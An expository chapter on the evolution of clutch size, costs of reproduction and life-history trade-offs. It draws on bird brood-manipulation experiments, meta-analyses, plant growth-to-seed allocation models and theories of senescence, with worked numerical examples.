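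Another explanation is that young from large broods do worse after they leave the nest. This can make the best clutch smaller even if raising more chicks does not harm the parents. In the worked example, if the recruits credited to each parent per fledgling fall by 0.01 with each additional chick, from 0.21 in a brood of five to 0.20 in a brood of six, then five eggs yield 0.630 recruits per parent and six yield 0.624. Five is then the better clutch even if the parent's survival does not change. Many biologists, including Godfray and colleagues, now count such effects when they define the Lack clutch as the one that adds most to the parent's fitness from a single nesting attempt.

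How much the quality of the young matters depends on how it affects their own reproduction. In *Clutch size, offspring performance, and intergenerational fitness*, Mangel, Rosenheim and Adler (1994) modelled a tiny parasitic wasp whose young share the body of a single insect. A clutch of five yields the most survivors, about 3.5, compared with 3.2 from a clutch of four. But a wasp from a larger clutch is smaller and carries fewer eggs. One that develops alone can carry about 17, while one from a clutch of four carries about 5.

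If each wasp lays only one clutch in its life, the best clutch in this model is four. Daughters from a clutch of four carry just enough eggs to lay four of their own, while daughters from a clutch of five carry too few to do so. If Mangel and colleagues had multiplied the number of survivors by the eggs each could carry, they would have concluded that the best clutch was two, because that method counts eggs the daughters would never use.

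A large brood can also reduce the parents' later breeding even if they survive. Great tits sometimes raise a second brood in the same summer. In *Effect of experimentally altered brood size on frequency and timing*, changing the size of the first brood affected how often the birds bred again that summer and how long they waited. *Reproductive effort and future parental competitive ability* reports that great tits with enlarged families gave up late broods. Nur describes an experiment on Norwegian rooks in which pairs that had raised enlarged broods fledged fewer young the following year, mainly because fewer of their eggs hatched.

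A delay reduces a parent's fitness further when the population is growing, because later offspring then make up a smaller share of it. Biologists who follow a pair only until its chicks fledge will miss these losses. In the worked example, a sixth chick gives each parent only 0.024 more recruits, so even a small reduction in later broods would cancel the gain.

Poorer-quality offspring, fewer later broods and lower parental survival can each explain why a bird lays one egg fewer than the most productive clutch size, and the main cause probably differs between species. Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins proposed another cause based on a 24-year study of great tits, in which bad years hurt large clutches most.

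A population may also fail to reach its local optimum because birds keep arriving from elsewhere. *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change* (Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2026) analysed great tit clutches on the Dutch island of Vlieland from 1980 to 2023. For eight of those years, researchers selected for small clutches in the west of the island and large ones in the east by controlling which local fledglings could join the breeding population. This reversed the original genetic difference between the two areas.

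The new difference disappeared within another eight years, although natural selection on clutch size was too weak to detect over that period. Immigrants contributed greatly to the change, and chance probably also played a part in the small western population. Godfray and colleagues raise a related problem with earlier studies, which is that ornithologists tend to work in good habitats. Some birds there may carry genes from poorer places, and could therefore lay fewer eggs than would be best where they now live.

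### Does each female lay the number she can raise?

Females in the same wood often lay different numbers of eggs. In 1988, Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery proposed the individual-optimization hypothesis, under which each female lays the number that is best for her, given her own condition and the food around her nest. Göran Högstedt had already found evidence for this in magpies in 1980. *Ecological harshness has a weak influence on reproductive trade-offs* (Bliard, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites his finding that the average clutch was best only for pairs on territories of average quality.

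In the worked example, each additional chick lowers every chick's chance of fledging by 0.08. If this figure were 0.06 on a rich territory and 0.11 on a poor one, with the parent's survival as before, the best clutches would be seven and four eggs. The pair with seven eggs would fledge 4.1 young on average, and the pair with four would fledge 2.2. Seven eggs on the poor territory would produce only 1.6 fledglings, though a biologist comparing the two nests might mistakenly conclude that the second pair should have laid more eggs.

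Such differences could explain why the most productive clutch in a population is often larger than the average one, even if no bird would gain by laying more. They can also hide the cost of reproduction, as differences in income do in the Y-model. In Högstedt's magpie data, which Nur reproduces, birds that lived for only one breeding season averaged 5.6 eggs per clutch, while those that lived for four or five seasons averaged 6.7.

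If the hypothesis is right, a pair should do best with a brood the same size as its own clutch. Researchers can test this by moving chicks between nests. In Pettifor's great tits, the estimated best brood was 0.42 chicks larger than the original clutch, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among pairs that raised broods of the same size, those that had laid more eggs produced more recruits. This suggests that clutch size reflected how well the parents could raise young.

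Tinbergen and Both (1999), in *Is clutch size individually optimized?*, found weaker results in another great tit population. They took broods that hatched on the same day from clutches of different sizes and adjusted them to a common size. If the females had matched their clutches to their abilities, those that laid more eggs should have been more successful. The results were inconsistent over three years, and the adjustment had no effect on the combined number of recruits and surviving parents. Godfray and colleagues describe an earlier dispute in which Nur and Pettifor's team reached opposite conclusions from each other after analysing the same great tit data with different statistical methods.

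Even where the hypothesis holds, it leaves open whether each female's clutch maximizes the recruits from that brood or her reproductive success over a lifetime. If every female laid her own most productive clutch, adding chicks to her brood would never increase her number of recruits. In populations where it does, females may be laying the number that is best over a lifetime, and any of the costs described above could be the reason. Individual differences explain why clutches vary within a population, and the Charnov–Krebs model explains why each female's clutch may be smaller than her most productive one.

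### Many small offspring or a few large ones

A mother can also divide the same resources among fewer, larger offspring. The ecologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell modelled this choice in 1974. If she has R units of resources and gives s units to each offspring, she can produce R/s of them. Let w(s) be the chance that an offspring given s units survives. The expected number of survivors is then

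R × w(s)/s.

A mother does best by giving each offspring the amount s that maximizes w(s)/s, where w(s) is the offspring's chance of survival. At that point w′(s) = w(s)/s, so the survival gained per extra unit equals the average survival per unit already given. As *Maternal effects on offspring size and number in mosquitofish, Gambusia holbrooki* explains, the model assumes diminishing returns on what a mother gives each offspring.

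For example, let w(s) be 1 − 1/s when s is above 1, and zero otherwise. An offspring that receives 2 units has a 50 percent chance of surviving, and one that receives 4 has a 75 percent chance. A mother with 12 units does best by producing six offspring of 2 units each, of which three survive on average. Four offspring of 3 units, or eight of 1.5, would leave her with only about 2.7 survivors. Each offspring would be more likely to survive with 4 units, but then she could produce only three, of which 2.25 would survive on average.

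The best offspring size does not depend on R. A mother with 24 units should have twelve offspring of the same size as before, so the model predicts that richer mothers will have more young but not larger ones. Godfray and colleagues note that when only one clutch matters, Smith and Fretwell's problem is often the same as Lack's. Smith and Fretwell solve for the amount each offspring gets and Lack solves for the number of offspring, but for a given R, either one determines the other.

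Barry Sinervo and Raymond Huey tested the value of size directly by removing yolk from lizard eggs. The hatchlings were small but healthy, and they ran more slowly, which probably made them easier for predators to catch. Comparisons between species are harder to interpret because large animals have more resources to divide. In one analysis of waterfowl that allowed for body size, clutch size accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in egg weight. A later analysis with better controls raised this to at least 29 percent. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) reports that the expected relation between offspring size and number also appears in mammals after a correction for body size.

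Bliard and colleagues studied brood size and chick weight in great tits, using 58 years of records from the population in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, that gave rise to Lack's principle. The records cover 7,287 broods and more than 53,000 chicks. After allowing for the mother's weight and age and for conditions such as the weather, mothers with larger broods had lighter chicks in all kinds of years. The correlation was close to −1, the strongest possible negative correlation.

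Lighter chicks were at a disadvantage mainly in harsh seasons, when the spring was cold or dry or the wood was crowded. In milder years, a chick's weight had little clear relation to its chance of becoming a recruit. Unexpectedly, heavy chicks had a greater advantage in years with many beech nuts, an important winter food.

Bliard and colleagues found no correlation between brood size and the number of recruits, though the estimate was very uncertain. A large brood of light chicks may produce about as many recruits as a small brood of heavy ones. But the result also fits Lack's hypothesis. If intermediate broods produce the most recruits, the correlation can be close to zero because it measures only a straight-line trend. The count also misses young birds that leave the wood to breed elsewhere.

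In *Changing food availability and its effect on the heritability of offspring size*, great tits had both larger broods and heavier nestlings when food was more abundant. The Smith–Fretwell model predicts only larger broods. It assumes that a mother divides a fixed stock of food among her young all at once, but a great tit lays her eggs weeks before her chicks need the most food. If food is then more plentiful than usual, the extra food can go only to the chicks already in the nest.

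## Do parents that work harder pay for it?

The model of optimal effort depends on a cost of reproduction. But when researchers count the young that wild birds raise and check which parents are alive a year later, they find that, on average, parents with larger clutches survive better.

### Why observation misleads

Van Noordwijk and de Jong's Y-model implies that this pattern can arise even when raising more chicks lowers a parent's chance of survival, if some birds have more food to divide between their chicks and themselves. Suppose two birds of the same species spend 10 units of food on each chick, and a parent's percent chance of surviving the year equals the number of units it keeps for itself. The first bird has a good territory and gathers 110 units. It raises six chicks, keeps 50 units and has a 50 percent chance of surviving. The second bird gathers 80 units, raises four chicks,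 keeps 40 units and has a 40 percent chance.

A biologist comparing the two nests would find that the parent with two more chicks was 10 percentage points more likely to survive. Now suppose the biologist moves one chick from the second nest to the first. The first bird then keeps 40 units and the second keeps 50, so the bird with the larger brood is now more likely to die. Each chick lowers its parent's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The biologist couldn't see this effect in the untouched nests because the bird with more chicks also had more food.

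The same reasoning gives a formula for a whole population. Let A be a bird's income and p the share it spends on its young, and suppose that the two vary independently. The covariance between spending on young and spending on survival, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, is then

m(1 − m) × Var(A) − Var(p) × E(A²),

where m is the average effort, Var stands for the variance and E(A²) is the average of the squared incomes. Differences in income push the covariance up, and differences in effort push it down. If the average effort is one half and incomes have a standard deviation of 20 percent of their mean, the covariance is positive unless the standard deviation of effort exceeds about 0.1. Fairly ordinary differences between territories could therefore hide the trade-off.

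Moving chicks between nests at random removes this bias, because each group then contains about the same mix of well-fed and badly fed parents. Any later difference in survival between the groups must come from the change in brood size or from chance.

### Kestrels after one hard summer

*Parental energy and fitness costs in birds* (Deerenberg, 1996) describes an experiment of this kind that Deerenberg ran with Serge Daan and Cor Dijkstra on 200 pairs of Dutch kestrels. When the chicks were about a week old, the researchers moved two from one nest to another with a similar laying date and clutch size, and left other nests unchanged as controls. Kestrels accept new chicks as their own, and the parents with enlarged broods spent more of the day hunting. They fledged 6.4 young on average, compared with 4.6 in control nests and 3.0 in reduced ones.

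A year later, the researchers found 61 percent of the parents with reduced broods alive in the study area, compared with 50 percent of the controls and 46 percent of the parents with enlarged broods. Earlier studies had relied on return rates like these, but a missing bird may have moved away after a bad season instead of dying. The kestrel team therefore used the public's reports of 63 ringed birds found freshly dead. Of these, 9 of the 15 parents given two extra chicks (60 percent) had died by the end of the first winter, compared with 14 of the 48 with control or reduced broods (29 percent).

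Parents from the different groups were found dead at similar distances from the study area, which counts against the idea that those with enlarged broods had moved to places where people were more likely to find them. Some kestrels took part in more than one year, so the 63 cases involve only 39 birds, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only each bird's first experiment. The size of the difference is uncertain, because 9 deaths in 15 cases is consistent with a death rate anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

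The extra deaths came long after the chicks had left. From June to October, about one parent in nine died regardless of brood size, and death rates differed between the groups only from November to March. Predators are therefore unlikely to have been catching overworked parents on their hunting trips. Deerenberg and her colleagues suggest that hard work may have weakened the birds' immune systems, so that they died once the weather turned cold and food became scarce.

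Among 25 parents measured, those with enlarged broods used only about 5 percent more energy a day than the controls and 22 percent more than those with reduced broods. But parents with enlarged broods died at nearly three times the rate of those with reduced broods. If these figures are roughly right, kestrels normally work near a level beyond which the risk of death rises steeply.

### Jackdaws after many hard summers

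Kestrel parents usually faced the extra work for only one season. Jelle Boonekamp enlarged or reduced the broods of Dutch jackdaws, giving each bird the same treatment every year it returned to breed. According to the University of Groningen's *Large family shortens lives of jackdaw parents*, birds that raised enlarged broods lived 34 percent shorter lives than birds that raised reduced ones, and their death rate rose three times as fast with age.

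One group usually cared for four or five chicks and the other for two or three, and no group kept its natural brood size. The 34 percent could therefore include both years lost by parents with extra chicks and years gained by parents with fewer. The experiment shows that brood size affects lifespan, but not how much longer a jackdaw would live if it raised one chick fewer than usual.

The estimated effect became smaller when Boonekamp, Bauch and Verhulst (2020), in *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort*, extended the sample from 186 birds to 320. Parents with enlarged broods could expect to live another 3.8 years from the start of the treatment, 19 percent less than the 4.7 years for parents with reduced broods. With each year of treatment, the logarithm of the death rate rose 1.56 times as steeply in the enlarged-brood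 group as in the reduced-brood group. In the first year, 69 percent of each group survived. By the fifth year, the fitted death rate was about one and a half times as high in the group with enlarged broods.

The chicks bore much of the burden. Enlarged broods held 5.3 chicks on average just after the exchange but 2.9 by day 30, shortly before fledging, while reduced broods fell from 1.9 to 1.5. Boonekamp also found that telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shortened faster in chicks from large broods, and that chicks whose telomeres shortened quickly were less likely to reach adulthood.

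The parents' later breeding fits the idea of terminal investment. In the seasons after their first enlarged brood, they laid larger eggs than parents of reduced broods, though not more of them, and their chicks' survival gradually improved. Boonekamp and colleagues conclude that birds with fewer years left put more effort into breeding, though they inferred this effort from the eggs and chicks rather than measuring it directly.

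### Experiments and observations combined

In *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* (2025), Lucy Winder, Mirre Simons and Terry Burke tested whether such harm to parents is general by combining 78 estimates of how the number of young in a nest affects a parent's chance of surviving to the next year. The estimates came from 46 papers on 30 bird species. For 58 of the estimates, researchers had changed the size of the brood. The other 20 used natural variation in clutch size, in the same or closely related species where possible.

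The two kinds of study gave opposite results, as in the example of the two birds. Winder and her colleagues measured the effect on the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying. The table also applies their estimates to a parent that would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of surviving.

| Change in the number of young | Experiments: change in log odds | Experiments: parent's survival | Observation: change in log odds | Observation: parent's survival |
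|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| One more egg or chick | −0.05 | 49% | +0.07 | 52% |
| Twice the species' average | −0.27 | 43% | +0.39 | 60% |

The difference between the experiments and the observations was too large to be due to chance on either measure. In the experiments alone, adding one chick did not clearly reduce parents' survival, but a proportional increase in brood size did. The proportional measure is better for comparing species, because one more chick is a 50% increase for a bird that usually raises two but only about 9% for a bird that raises eleven. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results, which include reduced parental survival in the experiments.

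The positive result from the observational studies probably reflects differences in income, health and territory, which biologists lump together as individual quality. But some birds lay fewer eggs in the last year of their lives, perhaps because they are already in decline, and this could explain part of the result. Small clutches would then be associated with early death even if all birds had started out equally strong.

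To find out whether such a small drop in survival could limit clutch size, Winder and colleagues projected its effect over a lifetime. As an illustration, a parent that survives each year with probability s breeds in 1/(1 − s) seasons on average. If s is 50 percent and the parent lays five eggs a year, it breeds in two seasons and lays 10 eggs. If it lays six eggs a year, the average drop measured in the experiments lowers s to 48.7 percent, and the parent lays 11.7 eggs over its life. For the sixth egg to bring no gain, s would have to fall to 40 percent, a drop about eight times as large as the one measured.

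The published projections covered clutches of 2 to 10 eggs, survival rates from 20 to 70 percent, and one to five extra chicks in every year of a parent's life. When the projections used the average reduction in parental survival, larger clutches increased lifetime output, especially in short-lived species with small clutches. For five species with realistic combinations of clutch size and survival, Winder and colleagues used the reduction predicted for each. Larger clutches then increased lifetime output only slightly, and the number of extra chicks made little difference. They conclude that parental survival exerts very little selection on clutch size within a species' normal range, which could help explain why birds of the same species lay such different numbers of eggs.

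Their evidence that costs matter only beyond a species' normal range is that the experiments had the strongest effects in species with the smallest clutches, where one extra chick is a large increase. This is suggestive, but the analysis assumed a straight-line relation between brood size and the log odds of survival within each study, so it could not show whether the cost stays low up to some brood size and then rises sharply, or rises steadily throughout.

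### Do parents with more chicks work much harder?

A weak effect on survival could also mean that the experiments did not increase the parents' effort very much. McKinnon and colleagues looked at effort rather than survival, in a meta-analysis of 313 estimates of how often parents visited the nest or how much food they brought. Parents with enlarged broods increased their care by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and those with reduced broods cut it by 0.47.

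These averages may overstate the change in work. The number of feeding trips clearly changed with brood size, but the weight of food delivered did not, though only 27 of the estimates measured weight. Parents of large broods may make more trips by accepting smaller prey that they can find quickly. If so, each chick gets less food and the parent works only slightly harder. Most of the harm then falls on the chicks, and researchers who follow only the parents will underestimate it.

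McKinnon and colleagues also tested predictions about which species should respond most to changes in brood size. A parent that can expect many later broods should be reluctant to work harder when its brood is enlarged and quick to work less when its brood is reduced.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Parents care more for enlarged broods and less for reduced ones | Supported |
| Parents respond more strongly to reductions than to enlargements | Supported |
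| Species with high adult survival increase care less and reduce it more | Not supported |
| Species with small clutches increase care less and reduce it more | Not supported |
| Species with several broods a year increase care less and reduce it more | Weak support, for enlargements only |

The failed predictions are those that follow most directly from the idea of residual reproductive value, so they count somewhat against the theory. No species trait explained more than 5 percent of the variation in the full dataset. But it is hard to compare species fairly. The two longest-lived species, a tropicbird and a skua, lay only one or two eggs, so an extra chick doubles or nearly doubles their work, and there may be no chick to remove. A species may also live long because its parents avoid care that would harm them or because care does them little harm, and these two explanations lead to different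 predictions. Nearly half of the estimates came from great tits, pied flycatchers and house sparrows, which leaves few data for the rest of the range.

It is also unclear what a parent's response to extra chicks reveals about its evolved priorities. Predators and starvation often shrink a brood, but broods never grow naturally once all the eggs have hatched, so selection has had no chance to shape a response to added chicks. Parents reacted about as strongly to changes in brood size lasting a day or less as to longer ones, which suggests that they respond to the overall noise of begging. A parent following such a simple rule might overwork itself for an enlarged brood even when restraint would leave it with more offspring.

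The most useful studies would measure both effort and survival in the same parents. According to McKinnon and colleagues, Santos and Nakagawa found only 11 such studies in their 2012 review. This is too few to tell whether the parents that increased their effort most were also the most likely to die.

### Selecting flies for late breeding

Changing a bird's workload shows how that bird responds, but evolution depends on inherited differences. Even if extra chicks exhaust a parent, the genes that lead some birds to lay larger clutches might not shorten their lives. Breeding experiments can test for a genetic link between reproduction and lifespan by selecting for one over many generations and measuring changes in the other.

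*Mechanisms underlying reproductive trade-offs* (Edward and Chapman, 2011) reviews such experiments on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In 1981, Michael Rose and Brian Charlesworth reported breeding each new generation only from older adults, so flies that died young or stopped laying early left no descendants. The selected flies came to lay fewer eggs early in adult life. Others, including Bas Zwaan in 1999, found that flies selected directly for long life also commonly became less fertile. Selecting flies for heavy laying at a young age often shortened their lives.

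These results suggest that the flies carry genes that lengthen life but reduce early egg-laying, or the reverse. The theory requires this kind of trade-off, which prevents selection from increasing both traits without limit. Differences in individual quality can't easily explain the results, because if some flies were better at everything, selecting for long life should have increased early egg-laying too.

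Laboratory selection can miss trade-offs because, as Edward and Chapman point out, flies in bottles have steady conditions and plenty of food, while many trade-offs appear only under stress. In some experiments, the genetic correlation between two fitness-related traits changed from positive to negative as selection continued. Winder and colleagues cite studies of guppies, killifish and fruit flies that found no trade-off between reproduction and lifespan. They also cite a meta-analysis of genetic studies in which survival often correlated positively with other life-history traits.

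Both sets of findings can be true. Some genes may shift resources between eggs and survival, while others affect how much an animal has to divide. A fly with few harmful mutations may gather more food, lay more eggs and live longer, much like a bird with a good territory. The genetic correlation between reproduction and survival then depends on whether genetic differences in dividing resources are larger in that population than those in acquiring them. A positive correlation does not rule out a trade-off, but it means that selection can improve both traits for a while by removing harmful mutations.

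### Does a weak survival cost undermine the theory?

The bird data weaken a common explanation that parents lay fewer eggs than they could because a larger brood would shorten their lives. If the average estimate is roughly right, the effect on parents' survival is usually too small by itself to keep larger clutches from evolving. It could still matter in particular species, such as the kestrel.

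But Williams's argument concerns everything a parent loses by working harder, including later broods, and the value of the extra young depends on how well they do. In the five-egg example, the sixth egg increased lifetime output by 17 percent only on the assumption that each chick's prospects stayed the same. If a larger brood lowers each chick's chance of becoming a breeding adult by about a seventh, the gain disappears. A reduction of that size is plausible, since Pettifor's enlarged great tit broods fledged about a quarter more young than the controls but did not produce significantly more recruits.

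A reviewer made this objection to an early version of the work by Winder and colleagues, who replied in the published *Author Response*. They wrote that species differ too much for a general calculation, since some parents hatch spare chicks that they let die in poor years, and chicks of other species catch up in growth later. They also thought it a mistake to look for an unmeasured trade-off whenever the expected one proves small, because there are endless places where one might be. This second point is a serious one about the theory, because no experiment can refute a trade-off that biologists can always move to some other trait.

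A fuller test of the theory measures all the main costs of raising young in the same population. Winder and colleagues acknowledge that the few studies to do this, on kestrels and great tits, concluded that the usual brood size was best only when the researchers combined the separate costs, including the cost to the parents' survival. These studies support the theory in a way that evidence of a single cost cannot, although they cover very few species.

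Most experiments also last only one season. Edward and Chapman distinguish income breeders, which fuel reproduction with food they gather at the time, from capital breeders, which draw on stored reserves. Reserves can carry a parent through one hard season, so the harm may appear only in a bad winter or after several large broods. This fits the jackdaws, whose survival was normal after one year but fell behind later. But each jackdaw kept the same treatment for life, so the results cannot show whether the damage from each season simply adds up or grows faster than that.

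A nearly flat projection is also weaker evidence against a strong trade-off than it may seem. A reviewer of a revised version, Winder's *The optimal clutch size revisited*, argued that a model with a strong trade-off could produce the same figure. Fitness is always nearly level close to a smooth optimum, because the gains and losses from a small change almost cancel. In the earlier worked example, where the best effort was 0.46, raising effort from 0.36 to 0.56 cuts the parent's chance of survival from 70 to 55 percent, but the growth factor stays within about 1 percent of its maximum. That loss of survival is large, and it determines where the optimum lies. The bird data are surprising because the effect on survival itself is small, and the flat projection adds little to that surprise.

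In the same example, full effort lowers the growth factor by 24 percent. No brood experiment has tested effort close to that level. The kestrels with two extra chicks used only about 5 percent more energy than the controls, and parents of any species can respond to more work than they can manage by letting some chicks starve. These experiments show how the harm to parents changes around the effort that birds already make, but not how steeply it rises beyond that.

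Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of reproductive effort. Species that produce many young each year generally have short adult lives. Winder and colleagues attribute this pattern to breeding reducing parents' survival, weakly within a species and strongly across larger differences in effort. The pattern is consistent with that explanation but does not show how much breeding reduces survival, because high adult mortality from other causes also favours heavy breeding. High output and short lives would therefore go together even if breeding did little harm.

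## Why do organisms grow and repair themselves when they could be breeding?

Many organisms live for years before making any reproductive effort. A larger body usually gathers more light or food, so a young tree or fish that grows first can often produce more offspring later than it forgoes by waiting. If it uses the extra energy to grow again, its growth compounds, much as a population's does.

### When should a plant stop growing?

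Annual plants are the simplest case because they live for a single season. Each day, a plant can use what it makes by photosynthesis to build leaves, stems and roots, which increase how much it can make later, or to build seed, which does not. *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time or by limiting resources* (Cohen, 1971) works out which division gives the most seed by the end of the season. If the length of the season is fixed, the plant should put everything into growth until a certain day and everything into seed from then on.

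Suppose a plant's vegetative mass (its leaves, stems and roots) grows at 5 percent a day, compounded continuously, and the season lasts 100 days. Once the plant switches to making seed, its vegetative mass stops growing and its daily production stays constant. *Constrained growth flips the direction of optimal phenological responses among annual plants* (Lindh, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) calculates total seed as this daily production multiplied by the number of days left. In the table, all masses are multiples of the plant's starting mass.

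| Day of switch | Vegetative mass | Seed made per day | Total seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 0.37 | 22 |
| 60 | 20.1 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 80 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 55 |
| 90 | 90.0 | 4.50 | 45 |
| 100 | 148.4 | 7.42 | 0 |

A plant that makes seed from the first day produces 5 times its starting mass in seed. One that starts making seed on day 80 produces about 55 times its starting mass, the most it can achieve. A plant that never stops growing becomes the largest but leaves no seed.

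Day 80 is the best time to switch because a unit of new leaf yields 0.05 units of seed a day, so it takes 20 days to yield the one unit of seed the plant could have made directly. With 50 days left, a unit of production put into leaves will yield at least 2.5 units of seed. With 10 days left, it will yield only half a unit. The comparison is the same for every unit the plant produces on a given day, so the best plan is to switch all at once from making only leaves to making only seed. Mathematicians call this kind of solution bang-bang control.

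In Cohen's version, the plant can also recover material from its leaves at the end of the season. If leaves make up half of the vegetative body and the plant can turn a fifth of their weight into seed, each unit of growth yields an extra 0.1 units of seed. Growth then needs only 18 days to yield as much seed as the plant could have made instead of growing, and the best day to switch to making seed is day 82.

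Insect colonies that last one summer face a similar choice. Workers gather food but usually leave no offspring, so producing them counts as growth. New queens and males correspond to a plant's seeds. The thesis *Optimal time–energy allocation and the evolution of colony demography among eusocial insects* found that, with constant returns, a colony should produce only workers until about one generation before the season ends, and then only queens and males. Colonies of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* and the oriental hornet do switch suddenly. With diminishing returns, a colony in the model can also produce both at once.

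### What changes the best time to switch?

The plant in the example spends the last 20 days making seed however long the season is, so in a 110-day season it switches from growth to seed on day 90. If the plant grows at 10 percent a day, a leaf takes only 10 days to produce as much as went into building it, so the plant should switch on day 90 of a 100-day season. At 1 percent a day, a leaf would take the whole season to produce that much, and the plant should make seed from the start.

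The best time to switch from growth to reproduction comes earlier when plants are more likely to die. Suppose that plants die at a rate of 2 percent a day but that seed they have already made survives. Because a new leaf may now be lost early, it needs about 25 days instead of 20 to produce, on average, as much as was used to build it, and the best switch comes on about day 74. At a death rate of 4 percent a day, it comes on day 60. At 5 percent or more, a new leaf never produces that much on average. Lindh and colleagues proved that a sudden switch is still best when mortality is constant.

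They also studied plants whose growth slows with size, because upper leaves shade lower ones and stems use up material without producing any. Suppose the plant in the example follows a logistic curve, so that its growth slows steadily and stops at 20 times the starting mass. The best time to switch from growth to seed is then about day 44, and the plant makes 12 times its starting mass in seed. It would gain little by growing further once it was near its maximum size.

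Such limits can reverse the effect of better growing conditions. If the maximum growth rate of this plant is 2 percent a day, it should switch on about day 37. Raising the rate to 5 percent delays the switch to day 44, but raising it to 10 percent brings it forward to day 27, because the plant takes much less time to reach the size at which growth slows.

Lindh and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which extra carbon dioxide made broad-leaved annuals flower earlier and grasses flower later. The broad-leaved plants may have been closer to their size limits. But extra carbon dioxide can also lengthen the season, and the model predicts that a longer season would make both groups flower later. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure how growth slows with size in each species and whether its season changed.

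Plants more often switch from growth to reproduction gradually than suddenly, although some lupins switch quickly. Lindh and colleagues cite one test on annual plants in which the predicted date of a sudden switch was close to the time of the actual, gradual one. The all-or-nothing plan may therefore predict the timing well even when the switch is gradual.

Uncertainty about when the season will end may explain some gradual transitions. Cohen found that the best transition is gradual when the length of the season varies at random, and that it takes more days as the variation increases. But uncertainty alone does not always make the best transition gradual. *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* (Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues, 2022) models plants that are safe for a fixed period and may then die at any time. It proves that the best plan still has at most one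 sudden switch if each additional unit of seed adds at least as much to fitness as the one before.

When making more seed brought diminishing returns, it was best over a wide range of conditions for plants to spend a period growing and seeding at the same time. Returns can diminish because seedlings crowd one another. They can also diminish when one frost is likely to kill all plants of a type, since a large harvest in another year may not make up for a year without seed. Koshkin and colleagues found that plants should start making seed earlier when they are more likely to die at the same time.

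### Age at maturity

For organisms that live longer than a season, no fixed date determines when they should stop growing. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive a rule for the case in which an organism's yearly fecundity, m, depends on its age at maturity and stays constant afterwards. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

m′/m > r + μ,

where m′/m is the proportional gain in fecundity from waiting longer, r is the population's growth rate and μ is the death rate. An organism that waits may die before it breeds, and later offspring count for less if the population is growing. The best age at maturity is the one at which the two sides become equal.

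Suppose fecundity is proportional to age at maturity, so m′/m is one divided by that age. In a steady population with a death rate of 0.1 a year, the best age at maturity is 10 years. A death rate of 0.2 reduces it to 5 years. If the population grows at 0.05 a year and the death rate is 0.1, the best age is about 6.7 years. When young and adults die at different rates, only the death rate of the young enters the rule directly, because the young are the ones that risk dying before they mature.

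The same reasoning applies to body size. Tannira and Bettencourt use a growth model in which energy intake rises with the three-quarter power of body mass, while the energy needed for upkeep rises in proportion to mass. If each unit of energy produces the same number of offspring, the animal should grow until an additional unit of mass increases its net energy income by r + μ, and then put all of that income into breeding. The best adult mass is very sensitive to danger, falling by about a third if the sum of r, μ and the upkeep energy per unit of mass rises by 10 percent.

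Fish and reptiles often keep growing after they start to breed, which this version of the model does not allow. Diminishing returns on the energy put into offspring can make growing and breeding at the same time the best strategy, as in plants. Kozłowski (1999) found another explanation with a model in which good and bad seasons alternate. It qualitatively reproduces the growth of fish, reptiles, amphibians and some long-lived invertebrates.

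Fishing raises adult mortality, so it should favour earlier breeding. Audzijonyte and Richards (2018), in *The energetic cost of reproduction and its effect on optimal life-history strategies*, modelled fish that need a minimum energy reserve before they can reproduce. Heavier fishing favoured earlier maturity, but the required reserve limited how early a fish could mature. When fishing was very heavy, fish could increase their fitness further only by spending most of their reserves on reproduction.

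### Why repair is incomplete

An adult body also needs repair, and nearly all animals deteriorate with age. In *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence* (1957), Williams thought it remarkable that an animal can build its body from a single cell but cannot do the seemingly simpler job of maintaining it. In the nineteenth century, August Weismann had proposed that selection favours a death mechanism that removes worn-out individuals from the population. Williams objected that, other things being equal, individuals that live longer leave more offspring, so selection should normally lengthen life.

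His own explanation starts from the fact that accidents, predators and disease kill some adults at every age. Even if animals did not age, fewer would be alive at 20 than at 10, so genes that act late in life would affect a smaller share of all reproduction. Suppose that 80 percent of adults survive each year, that they breed equally well at every age, and that deaths among newborns keep the population steady. Only 3.5 percent of an adult's expected offspring would come more than 15 years after maturity. A gene that killed all its carriers 15 years after maturity would still spread if it gave them 4 percent more offspring in each earlier year.

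Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy because one gene has several effects (pleiotropy) and those effects oppose each other. Williams imagined a gene that helps bones harden in youth but later hardens the arteries. Selection would also favour other genes that suppress the later harm, but this pressure would weaken as the harm shrank, so some harm would probably remain.

The theory depends on genes that have opposite effects at different ages, but Williams admitted that "convincing examples are hard to find". His best examples were two fruit-fly mutations that lengthened the lives of males in the laboratory but were rare in nature, which suggested that they did some harm earlier in life. Later experiments give stronger support, because selecting flies for long life often reduced their early fertility.

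A rival explanation, Peter Medawar's mutation-accumulation theory, needs no early benefit. It holds that harmful mutations that act late in life build up because selection is too weak to remove them. Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues (2024), in *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging*, point out that both processes can operate at once. They have different implications for reproductive effort, however, because deterioration from accumulated mutations brings the animal no compensating benefit.

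### The disposable soma

In 1977, Thomas Kirkwood proposed a physiological reason for incomplete repair, which became known as the disposable soma theory. An organism must copy the DNA in its eggs or sperm accurately, because errors there pass to its descendants. The rest of the body, which biologists call the soma, only has to last long enough to reproduce. Very accurate copying and repair in the soma uses energy that could go to growth or offspring, and Kirkwood called it "a luxury our genes do better to forego".

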